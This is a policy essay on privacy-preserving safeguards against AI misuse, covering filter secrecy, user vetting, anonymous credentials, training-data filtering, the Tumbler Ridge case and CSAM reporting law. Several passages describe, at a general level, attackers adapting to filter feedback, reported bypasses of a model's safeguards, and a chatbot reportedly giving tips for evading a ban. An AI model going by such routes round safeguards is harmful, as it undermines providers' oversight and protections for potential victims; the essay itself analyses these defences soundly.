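Proofs about training might help too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token check on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, excluding the time to commit to their weights. If such methods could prove which examples a filter was trained on, an auditor could search those examples for strike messages marked as harmful. The results would be useful evidence, but a filter can also flag texts unlike any in its training data.

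### Public filters and secret ones

The simplest way to let outsiders test a filter is to publish it. Unions, journalists and researchers could then try whatever texts worry them. But criminals could also try as many disguised requests as they liked on their own computers, where no one could ban them or notice their failures. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, attackers who adjusted to each "allow" or "block" succeeded far more often than those who didn't, and anyone running a published filter can get that feedback. Jin and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own system, a dishonest developer can first find a way around the open filter and then show users a valid proof that it ran.

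Secrecy protects a filter only partly, since attackers can also learn about it from the live service. The UK's AI Security Institute found a partial way around Fable 5's filter within hours. But attacks on a live service use up accounts and may warn the provider, giving it time to retrain the filter. That is a good reason to keep the weights of a filter for weapons or cyberattacks secret, but a much weaker reason to hide which categories the filter covers, because criminals already know that providers look for malware.

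A provider could combine a secret classifier with public limits on it. The provider would publish the definitions, the 16 permitted signals, the program that enforces them and a commitment to the classifier. Auditors would test the classifier in an enclave with messages the provider hadn't seen, publish the error rates by subject and sign the commitment. Users' software would send text only to enclaves running a signed version. Requiring signatures from groups with different interests, such as a child-protection charity and a civil liberties organisation, would make it harder to widen the filter secretly.

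Users would then have to trust the auditors, who may depend on the provider for payment and access. Audits also take time. After Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. If auditors had to approve every such change, people could keep using the workaround until the audit was finished. The provider could instead log an urgent update immediately and have it audited within a few days, but until then users would know only that the filter had changed.

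In the talk on privacy-preserving safeguards, Tetali, of OpenAI, also lists appeals and software updates as difficulties, along with trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs and incidents. Tetali calls this an open area and invites others to help set standards.

Privacy can conflict with maintenance when a filter malfunctions. If an update made a filter flag thousands of harmless users, engineers would normally read some of the flagged requests to find the fault. With a sealed filter, they could still see that the number of flags had jumped and restore the previous signed version, but to find the cause they would have to reproduce the error with invented prompts or ask affected users to share their own.

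## Safeguards that do not read content

Some safeguards against misuse do not in themselves require anyone to inspect a conversation. Besides filtering, a provider can check who its customers are, limit how much each of them uses the service, or train a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Other companies can also stop an attack after the model has answered.

### Vetting users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in "my code". A programmer might ask this to fix them, and an attacker might ask it about someone else's program. The text is the same in both cases, but knowing who is asking can help tell them apart. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted users more help with cybersecurity. In April it added tiers that give stronger capabilities to users who pass stricter checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI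 opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI now calls this programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* works in a similar way and has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and exploit development; specialised cybersecurity models |
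| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as responding to attacks |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

Individuals who want Daybreak need a paid plan and a physical security key for logging in, and they must pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations must provide more evidence. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with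 the US government.

Identity checks make bans much more effective. An attacker who needs 100 accounts to keep retrying will struggle if each account requires a different person's passport. But the checks don't stop an approved employee with bad intentions, or a thief who uses an approved employee's account. To make such theft harder, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026.

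Vetting can restrict unapproved users without a content filter only where the provider withholds a whole model from them, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. Unvetted users can use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, with standard safeguards, and approval for Daybreak Red only loosens those safeguards. OpenAI therefore still needs filters for users without that approval.

Vetting doesn't exempt approved users from monitoring either. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, unless their organisation already has an exemption. OpenAI doesn't include ZDR in Daybreak, and a ZDR customer that wants GPT-6 Cyber has to set up PSP. These users therefore reveal their identity as well as what they write.

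### What identity checks reveal

Identity checks can also reduce privacy. If a provider has only a pseudonym and an email address, a leaked chat may be hard to trace to its author. Once the provider has checked a passport, someone with access to the chats and the record of that check can attach a legal name to everything the account has written.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes one way to reduce this risk. Persona, an outside company, holds the ID and any selfie, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. An intruder in Anthropic's systems wouldn't find the images. Anthropic may still disclose verification data in response to a valid legal demand.

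Identity checks also apply to people who never asked for special access. Anthropic may ask for ID as part of routine checks, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells ordinary users that they may have to provide ID, without exceptions.

Some legitimate researchers will fail these checks or be unable to take them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it. Because of a technical error in verification, OpenAI also removed some individuals' access and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

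A blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers. Banks learn what is normal for each customer so they can spot unusual activity, and they watch riskier customers more closely. The comparison fits the retention rules well because in both cases monitoring begins with an identity check.

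### How a blind signature works

A provider can check that someone is entitled to use a service without learning which requests are theirs. The usual method is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s for untraceable digital cash. The user obtains a digital pass, called a token, and later redeems it anonymously.

The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, modulo *n*. Leaving out some padding that real systems add, the exchange goes like this:

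1. **Blind.** The user's phone picks a long random serial number and computes its hash, *h*. It also picks a secret random number *r* and sends the issuer *b* = *h* · *r*^*e* mod *n*.
2. **Sign.** The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token and returns *b*^*d* mod *n*.
3. **Unblind.** The returned value equals *h*^*d* · *r*, so the phone divides by *r* and gets *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*. This is the issuer's signature on *h*, which the issuer has never seen.
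4. **Spend.** The phone later sends the serial number and *s* with a request. The server checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*, and that nobody has used the serial number before.

With numbers far too small to be secure, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *h* = 5 and *r* = 2. The phone sends 7 and gets back 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14, and 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, which matches *h*.

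The issuer can't use its records to trace the token, because for any *b* it has signed and any token spent later, some value of *r* would connect them. Timing can still reveal who the user is if the phone fetches a token and spends it at once, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Anonymous credentials*. Fetching a batch of tokens in advance avoids this. The phone also has to send its request through a relay that hides the phone's internet address.

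### Rate limits without names

Blind signatures support rate limits because the issuer can count the tokens it signs for each account. If it signs 100 a day, the account can make 100 requests a day, and the server needs to keep only a list of used serial numbers.

Heavy users need a lot of tokens, though. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. A newer kind of credential can be used up to *N* times a day. It contains a secret key *K*, which the issuer signs without seeing. For the *i*th request of the day, the phone calculates the serial number

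*F*(*K*, date, *i*),

where *F* is a function whose results look random to anyone without *K*. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the number correctly and that *i* is one of the *N* permitted values. Anyone who makes more than *N* requests has to reuse a value of *i*, which produces a serial number the server has already seen.

In Cloudflare's tests, issuing one such credential for 1,000 uses was about 70 times faster than issuing 1,000 single tokens of the fastest standard type, but checking each use took longer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is drafting a specification, *ARC Cryptography* (2026).

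Simple tokens are already common. Cloudflare, Apple and Google use a standard called Privacy Pass, mostly to let people prove that they aren't bots, and Green thinks that billions of people probably use it every day. Brave uses unlinkable tokens for its AI assistant so that it can't connect a purchase of the paid version with the buyer's use of it.

Apple uses single-use tokens to limit requests to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the system operates in *Too Private to Tell*. A device proves to Apple that it is genuine and gets a token that lasts several days. The device exchanges this token through a relay for batches of about 50 single-use tokens and uses one for each request. When a user reaches the daily limit, Apple issues no more until about the next day.

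The researchers found that they could copy tokens from one Mac and use them on another. An attacker who had reached the daily limit could continue by using up the victim's allowance. The tokens weren't tied to a device, and Apple had deliberately made it impossible to see who was using them, so it couldn't tell the thief from the owner. Apple has since released a fix. Rate limits can therefore work with anonymous users, but anonymity makes stolen tokens harder to notice.

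### Bans without identification

If a filter catches someone asking for help with a weapon, the server can refuse the request. But with simple tokens, the server can't identify that person's other tokens, so it can't cancel them.

Green describes a way to ban a user without learning who they are. For each request, the server sends the phone a fresh random number *c*, and the phone returns *F*(*K*, *c*) with a proof that it used the key in its credential. To ban the user, the server puts that pair on a public list. From then on, every user has to prove, for each pair on the list, that their own key would have given a different result, which the banned user can't do. Every ban adds work to everyone's requests, so the list has to stay fairly short.

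Cloudflare suggests giving each user a hidden balance instead. After each request, the server issues a new credential with an updated balance, without learning the total. It deducts little or nothing for ordinary requests and much more for suspicious ones. If users start with 100 points and lose 20 for each suspicious request, the fifth such request uses up the balance, even if each came from a different conversation. The provider can therefore respond to repeated suspicious requests without linking or storing them.

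Software still has to assess each request as it arrives. False alarms also reduce the balance, so it would have to refill over time. The method can't catch a harmful task split across several requests if none of them looks suspicious.

A third approach uses money. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that users pay a deposit through Ethereum, the blockchain that Buterin co-founded, and then send paid requests anonymously. Each request uses a numbered ticket. The user's key *k* and the ticket's number determine a secret value *a*, and the user has to send

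*y* = *k* + *ax*,

where *x* is a hash of the request. One such equation doesn't reveal *k*, because *a* is also unknown. But if the user spends the same ticket on two different requests, the server has two equations with two unknowns. It can calculate *k* and claim the deposit.

That catches overspending, but the mathematics can't determine whether a prompt broke the rules. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy but not keep, so that it can't profit from false accusations. The public could see how often the provider destroyed a deposit. To dispute a penalty, a user might still have to reveal the prompt.

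All these bans fail if a banned person can get a new credential. The issuer therefore has to tie credentials to something scarce, such as a device, a deposit or a verified identity. A service could combine an identity check with anonymous use by giving each verified person one credential. Persona, which runs checks for OpenAI and Anthropic, describes its own blind-signature service in *Blind RSA*, though neither company mentions using it. Green shows that digital driving licences could let people prove their age or country without revealing their name, but Anthropic's checks don't accept them.

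With such a system, a provider could ban a user but couldn't give the police the user's name. The IETF draft standard *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards that depend on knowing who is abusing a service won't work with anonymous access.

### Recognising people by what they write

Anonymous tokens hide the account, but the text of a request can still identify its author. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) simulated a provider that already had users' earlier conversations under their names. The provider turned each new anonymous conversation into an embedding and matched it to the most similar earlier one.

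The provider correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of a small group of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of users of a general chatbot. It also wrongly claimed to recognise up to 10% of people whose earlier conversations it didn't have. Rewriting prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

A provider that keeps anonymous prompts for 30 days may still be able to work out who wrote some of them. Anonymous credentials therefore protect users best when the provider deletes the text immediately or can't read it, as with an enclave.

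### Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Developers can protect against misuse without monitoring users by removing dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't easily provide information it wasn't trained on. This safeguard also stays with the model when someone downloads it, unlike a filter that runs on the provider's servers.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used software to remove documents about dangerous biology from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on unrelated tasks.

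The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences, which developers add after the main training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents can include them there. The models were also small, and the tests mostly measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

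Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering the pretraining data lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over chance.

Hacking ability is harder to remove because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot took material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate but offset only a small part of its gain over its predecessor, which scored 33%.

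### Stopping attacks outside the chat

Some attacks require materials as well as information. To make a virus from instructions, for example, an attacker usually needs DNA, which many laboratories order from specialised manufacturers. A manufacturer that checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model helped.

This kind of screening has its own privacy problem. Customers' orders can contain trade secrets, and the list of dangerous sequences could itself help an attacker. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), Baum, Berlips and colleagues describe SecureDNA, which hides both. In outline, it uses a method much like a blind signature:

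1. The manufacturer's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number, *h*. It picks a random number *r* and sends *h*^*r* to a group of key servers.
2. Each server holds part of a secret key, *k*. Together they return *h*^(*rk*) without learning *h*.
3. The manufacturer's computer removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*, and sends this to a database.
4. The database contains the dangerous sequences in the same scrambled form, so it can find a match without seeing the order.

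The researchers ran the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. The system hides the ordered sequence from whoever runs the screening, but the manufacturer still has to read it to make the DNA.

Screening doesn't help if the attacker finds a manufacturer that doesn't screen, or owns a machine that makes DNA. AI can also design proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening software missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, even after improvements.

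For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent is fixing the software. Once a company repairs a flaw, an attacker can't use it, even with an unmonitored model. AI models can speed up this work. In a test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first Astra model found and used two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which OpenAI was reporting to its maintainers. But Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the flaws are already known. Attackers can learn from a published fix where a flaw was, so users have to install the fix quickly.

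Defences outside the chat service work only if causing harm requires a further step that someone else controls. They do little against AI-generated images of child abuse, because the harm is done once the model produces the image.

### Models that no provider can monitor

Open-weight models limit what any provider can achieve by monitoring. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, train it to stop refusing requests, and leave out the filters. No company then receives the prompts, so none can scan them or close the user's account.

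In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. The calculation uses general benchmarks, so the gap could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology.

Some people conclude that monitoring achieves little, because a capable attacker can avoid it by using a slightly weaker model now or by waiting three months for an open model as good as today's best. On this view, monitoring would mainly catch careless criminals, and everyone else would lose some privacy.

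That conclusion is too strong, because running the best open models takes money and skill. One participant in a discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal estimated that suitable hardware costs roughly $50,000. Attackers can rent computers for much less, but many criminals are careless or in a hurry and will use whatever is easiest. Even when open models are available, a business still needs to know if someone has stolen its credentials.

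The other conclusion is that monitoring gives defenders more time. When OpenAI launched its vetting programme in February 2026, it expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. It gave this as a reason to let defenders use its best models first.

The value of the extra time depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find a software flaw, and attackers get an equally good open model 90 days later. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, 12.5% are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. If patching half of them takes a year, 84% are still vulnerable. In biology, three months is short compared with the time needed to develop a vaccine or persuade DNA manufacturers to screen orders.

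The argument about time also applies only to abilities that open models don't yet have. Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule in June 2026 because Fable 5 was unusually capable. If open models caught up with Fable 5's dangerous abilities in three months, storing its users' text after September would have given defenders little extra time against attackers who could run those models.

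## What follows a flag: human review, reports to police and the law

Once monitoring has flagged someone, the provider has to decide whether an employee should read the conversation, whether to close the account and whether to tell anyone outside the company. A mistake can send police to an innocent person's home or leave a future victim without a warning.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI has described parts of its procedure since 2025. Classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). The response depends on what they find.

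If OpenAI's software detects that someone is planning to hurt other people, it sends the conversation to human reviewers. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, they can report the user to the police if they see an imminent threat to others. For self-harm, OpenAI instead trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest sources of help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and both the software and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parent. It promises to share only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager. Even a notice that quotes none of the conversation can reveal something the teenager has told nobody else.

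OpenAI's investigators look for organised misuse in patterns of behaviour across an operation instead of judging isolated exchanges. The company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, or about two a month. One was a crime group, reportedly based in Cambodia, that used AI to streamline its work. OpenAI also flagged accounts linked to the Chinese government that had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. Publishing such cases helps other companies recognise the same methods and needn't identify any ordinary user. But the number of disrupted networks doesn't show how many harmless accounts investigators examined to find them.

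De Mello Barreto (2025) argues in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that AI developers need central reporting systems to warn each other, because banned users can switch to another company's model. Technology companies already use such a system, Lantern, to exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, and OpenAI joined it in November 2026. Sharing signals makes bans harder to evade, but it can spread a mistaken flag to services the person has never misused.

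OpenAI introduced a milder response the same month. When someone tries to find child abuse material through ChatGPT, a warning explains the consequences and points to specialist help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A first-time user who is wrongly flagged therefore loses one conversation and a day's access, which is much less serious than a police investigation.

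| What OpenAI detects | What it may do | Who outside may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to hurt others | Have staff read the conversation; close the account | Police, if the case meets OpenAI's threshold |
| Serious self-harm by a teenager with a linked account | Have trained reviewers check it | A parent or emergency responders |
| Attempts to find child abuse material | Warn the user and pause access for 24 hours | Authorities, after repeated violations |
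| Uploaded child abuse images | Close the account | A national clearing house, then police |
| An organised scam or influence campaign | Investigate and close accounts | Readers of a threat report |

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Five of the victims were pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

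In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Its policy was to refer users only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported, and the company had not identified credible or imminent planning.

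Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account's activity, and some disagreed with that decision and wanted to alert Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, has an interest in stressing the company's responsibility, but the account of the disagreement comes from the newspaper.

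The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI disclosed in its letter that the attacker had opened a second account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. They included tips for avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The magazine didn't disclose its sources, so these details are less certain than what OpenAI has confirmed.

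OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting. Later that month Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. They told the minister that the company had changed its criteria since banning the account and would report it under the new ones. OpenAI also agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, according to The Logic, and to keep examining how it assesses imminent and credible risk. Global News asked when the new criteria had taken effect, but OpenAI didn't answer. If they were in force before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned.

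In March, Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) that Solomon had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again which ones to send to the RCMP. Ministers also threatened to impose changes through new bills on privacy and online harms. By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

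Reassessing stored conversations in this way could help police find a threat that reviewers had underestimated. It also means OpenAI could report people to the police under a rule it adopted after they wrote their messages.

OpenAI had scanned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, and its staff had read them, before the company decided not to tell the police. This weakens the case as an argument for closer monitoring, which it is often cited to support. Better detection of people who return after a ban might have helped, since the attacker continued to use ChatGPT. With a service like Incognito Chat, the provider would have had no conversations to review, so the case is still a serious argument against making every chat unreadable to the provider.

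Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police would have received descriptions of gun violence eight months beforehand, without evidence of an imminent plan. Cheng and Jones reported that the attacker had used Roblox's software to make a game in which players shot people in a mall, and that it had received only seven visits. The game was also ambiguous on its own, because many people make violent games. Police might have taken the game and the chats more seriously together, but different companies held them.

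### When a report does harm

A lower threshold would send more of these uncertain cases to the police. Because planned attacks are rare, most of the additional reports would probably concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some would be writing fiction, and others might be describing violent thoughts because they wanted help to resist them. Even a brief police visit could frighten a person in a mental health crisis and discourage others from asking a chatbot for help.

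Mistaken reports have already harmed people on other online services. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. Human review is a weak safeguard against such errors because a reviewer who sees only the picture doesn't know that a doctor needed it.

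A provider can reduce such harm by having reviewers read more of a person's conversations for context, but this intrudes further on that person's privacy. This may be justified for a possible threat, because a few more messages could show that a violent passage belongs to a novel. The provider could limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged exchange at first and requiring them to record a reason before opening others.

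Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for openness instead of more reports to the police. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would work on transparency about its referrals. Outsiders need to know how many users the company reports, and how many of them the police consider dangerous, to tell how many innocent people a lower threshold affects. They also need to know how many known attackers the company had reviewed but not reported, to tell what a higher threshold misses.

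American law leaves much of this to the provider. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications but makes exceptions, including for consent and for protecting the provider's property. According to de Mello Barreto, it also lets a provider tell the authorities when it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The act does not clearly require such a report. This exception may partly explain the wording of OpenAI's original threshold, which closely resembled it.

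### Child abuse images

The law gives providers much less choice about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code, a provider that finds apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but the section doesn't require the provider to search for it. NCMEC, a non-profit clearing house, reviews the reports and passes them to police.

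OpenAI chooses to search for child sexual abuse material, and its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes hash matching for known images and a classifier from the non-profit Thorn that looks for new ones among uploaded files. The company's child safety team closes the accounts involved and reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it. Human experts look at a case only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. If they find evidence that someone is still abusing a child, they investigate further and send NCMEC a supplemental report, which NCMEC can prioritize.

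These reports can include information about the user and the child, as well as the illegal content itself, according to OpenAI's child safety report for the first half of 2025. This information could lead to the rescue of a child who is still being abused, which a filter can't achieve if it only refuses to describe the image.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in that half-year, up from 947 in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. This 79-fold increase doesn't show that abuse on the service grew by the same factor. The number of reported pieces of content rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average report contained more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI also counts supplemental reports separately and may submit several reports about one user. Changes in the number of users, what they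 can upload and how well OpenAI detects abuse could explain much of the remaining increase.

The same policy explains why OpenAI keeps flagged images even for ZDR customers. Once the company finds apparent CSAM, it must report it, and since 2024 federal law has required providers to preserve the contents of a report for a year. A provider that looks for such images therefore cannot promise never to store anything and still comply with the law.

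The exception is easier to justify than similar storage for text would be. Possessing an abuse image is a crime in most countries, and a trained reviewer can often recognise abuse from the image alone. A written question about explosives is usually legal, and its meaning depends on who is asking and why. The exception also covers only flagged images, so it should never affect most ZDR customers. But a customer whose lawful medical pictures trigger the classifier has less protection than "zero data retention" suggests.

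### How to read the classifier's results

The number of lawful images employees see depends on the classifier's precision. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for previously unknown CSAM, which vetted organisations can use for free. It also published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performed in tests. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, say that other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards.

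| Result | Who reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 48% fewer flags than the older tool, with about as many abusive images found | OpenAI, on images users uploaded | Change in precision |
| Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | fal, an early partner | Precision of the most confident flags |
| One in four flagged cases led to a ban | invideo AI, an early partner | How often a flag led to action |
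| Detection of 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | SafetyKit, an early partner | Recall, the share of abuse the classifier finds |

The first result means that precision roughly doubled. If the older tool flagged *N* images, of which *T* showed abuse, its precision was *T*/*N*. The new classifier would flag 0.52*N* images and find about the same *T*, so its precision would be

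*T* / 0.52*N* ≈ 1.9 × *T*/*N*.

This agrees with OpenAI's estimate that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The new classifier can't find more abusive images than it flags, so *T* can be at most about 0.52*N*, which means at least about 48% of the older tool's flags in this comparison were wrong. If OpenAI had automatically reported every one of those flags, about half or more of the reports would have concerned lawful images.

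The doubling doesn't show how precise the new classifier is. If 10% of the older tool's flags were correct, about 19% of the new one's would be. If the older tool's figure was 40%, the new one's would be about 77%. Either would be a large improvement for the people reviewing the images, but in the first case they would still see about four lawful images for every abusive one.

The partners' results don't settle the question either. The 72% applies only to high-confidence flags, and less certain flags are probably wrong more often. Some of the other 28% might have shown abuse that was already known, since reviewers were counting new CSAM. At invideo AI, three in four flagged cases didn't lead to a ban. Some of those flags may still have been right, because a company can decide against a ban for other reasons, but the figure is a good argument against closing accounts automatically. To get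 access to the classifier, organisations must have a way for people to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

Precision also doesn't measure how many images a classifier misses. According to the model card, the main signal detected about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the first group, roughly two and a half to four times the miss rate for the others. If the test images resemble real cases, Black children are less likely to benefit from the scanning that every user undergoes.

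Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, but nobody can check without published results. Testing is difficult because, as OpenAI has noted, US law prohibits testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. OpenAI could train and test this classifier because NCMEC gave it controlled access to data from past cases, but outside researchers can't repeat the tests with their own images.

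### Private searches and state searches

The distinction between a duty to report and a duty to search has a constitutional basis. The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States against unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. Under the private search doctrine, police can usually examine what the company has already found without a warrant.

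That rule makes human review legally important. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known CSAM, and Google reported them without an employee opening them. A police officer then looked at the images without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the officer's search went further than Google's and violated the Fourth Amendment. Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way in 2020 because it considered a hash match reliable enough to show what the file contained.

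If the stricter rule applies and police need a warrant to open files that no employee has viewed, a company that wants police to act quickly has a reason to have an employee look first. The case for letting police open unseen files without a warrant is also weaker when a classifier flagged them, because a classifier only estimates whether a new image shows abuse. A provider could protect privacy by not letting its staff view flagged images, but police might then need a warrant before anyone could check them.

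If the government ordered the search, the Fourth Amendment could apply to the company. Courts can treat a private company as acting for the state when the government sufficiently encourages or takes part in its search. Appeals courts have upheld section 2258A partly because it does not require companies to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the court explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", as de Mello Barreto notes.

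A search by a private company may count as a government search even when the law doesn't require it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. A law requiring providers to scan every conversation for threats would put much more pressure on companies than the rules on optional tests did.

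Such a law could still be constitutional. The Court upheld the railway tests as reasonable because their main purpose was to prevent accidents. A government could similarly argue that scanning for biological weapons prevents disasters. But the argument would weaken if police used the same system to gather evidence of ordinary crimes. If a court found the searches unlawful, it could exclude the evidence, so a law meant to catch more offenders might help some of them avoid conviction.

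The government might reply that the Constitution doesn't protect text users have given to a company. This argument relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily share with others. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers.

Later decisions have weakened the doctrine for digital records. In 2010 an appeals court gave stronger protection to emails held by a service provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court did the same for records of a mobile phone's location. De Mello Barreto identifies three factors that courts have taken from *Carpenter*:

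- **How revealing the information is.** Conversations with a chatbot can directly expose intimate thoughts and relationships.
- **How much it covers.** AI services have many users, and one person may consult them about almost every part of life.
- **Whether people can avoid its collection.** This is the weakest factor for AI chat, because users choose to type each question, but it could become stronger as companies build AI into ordinary work software.

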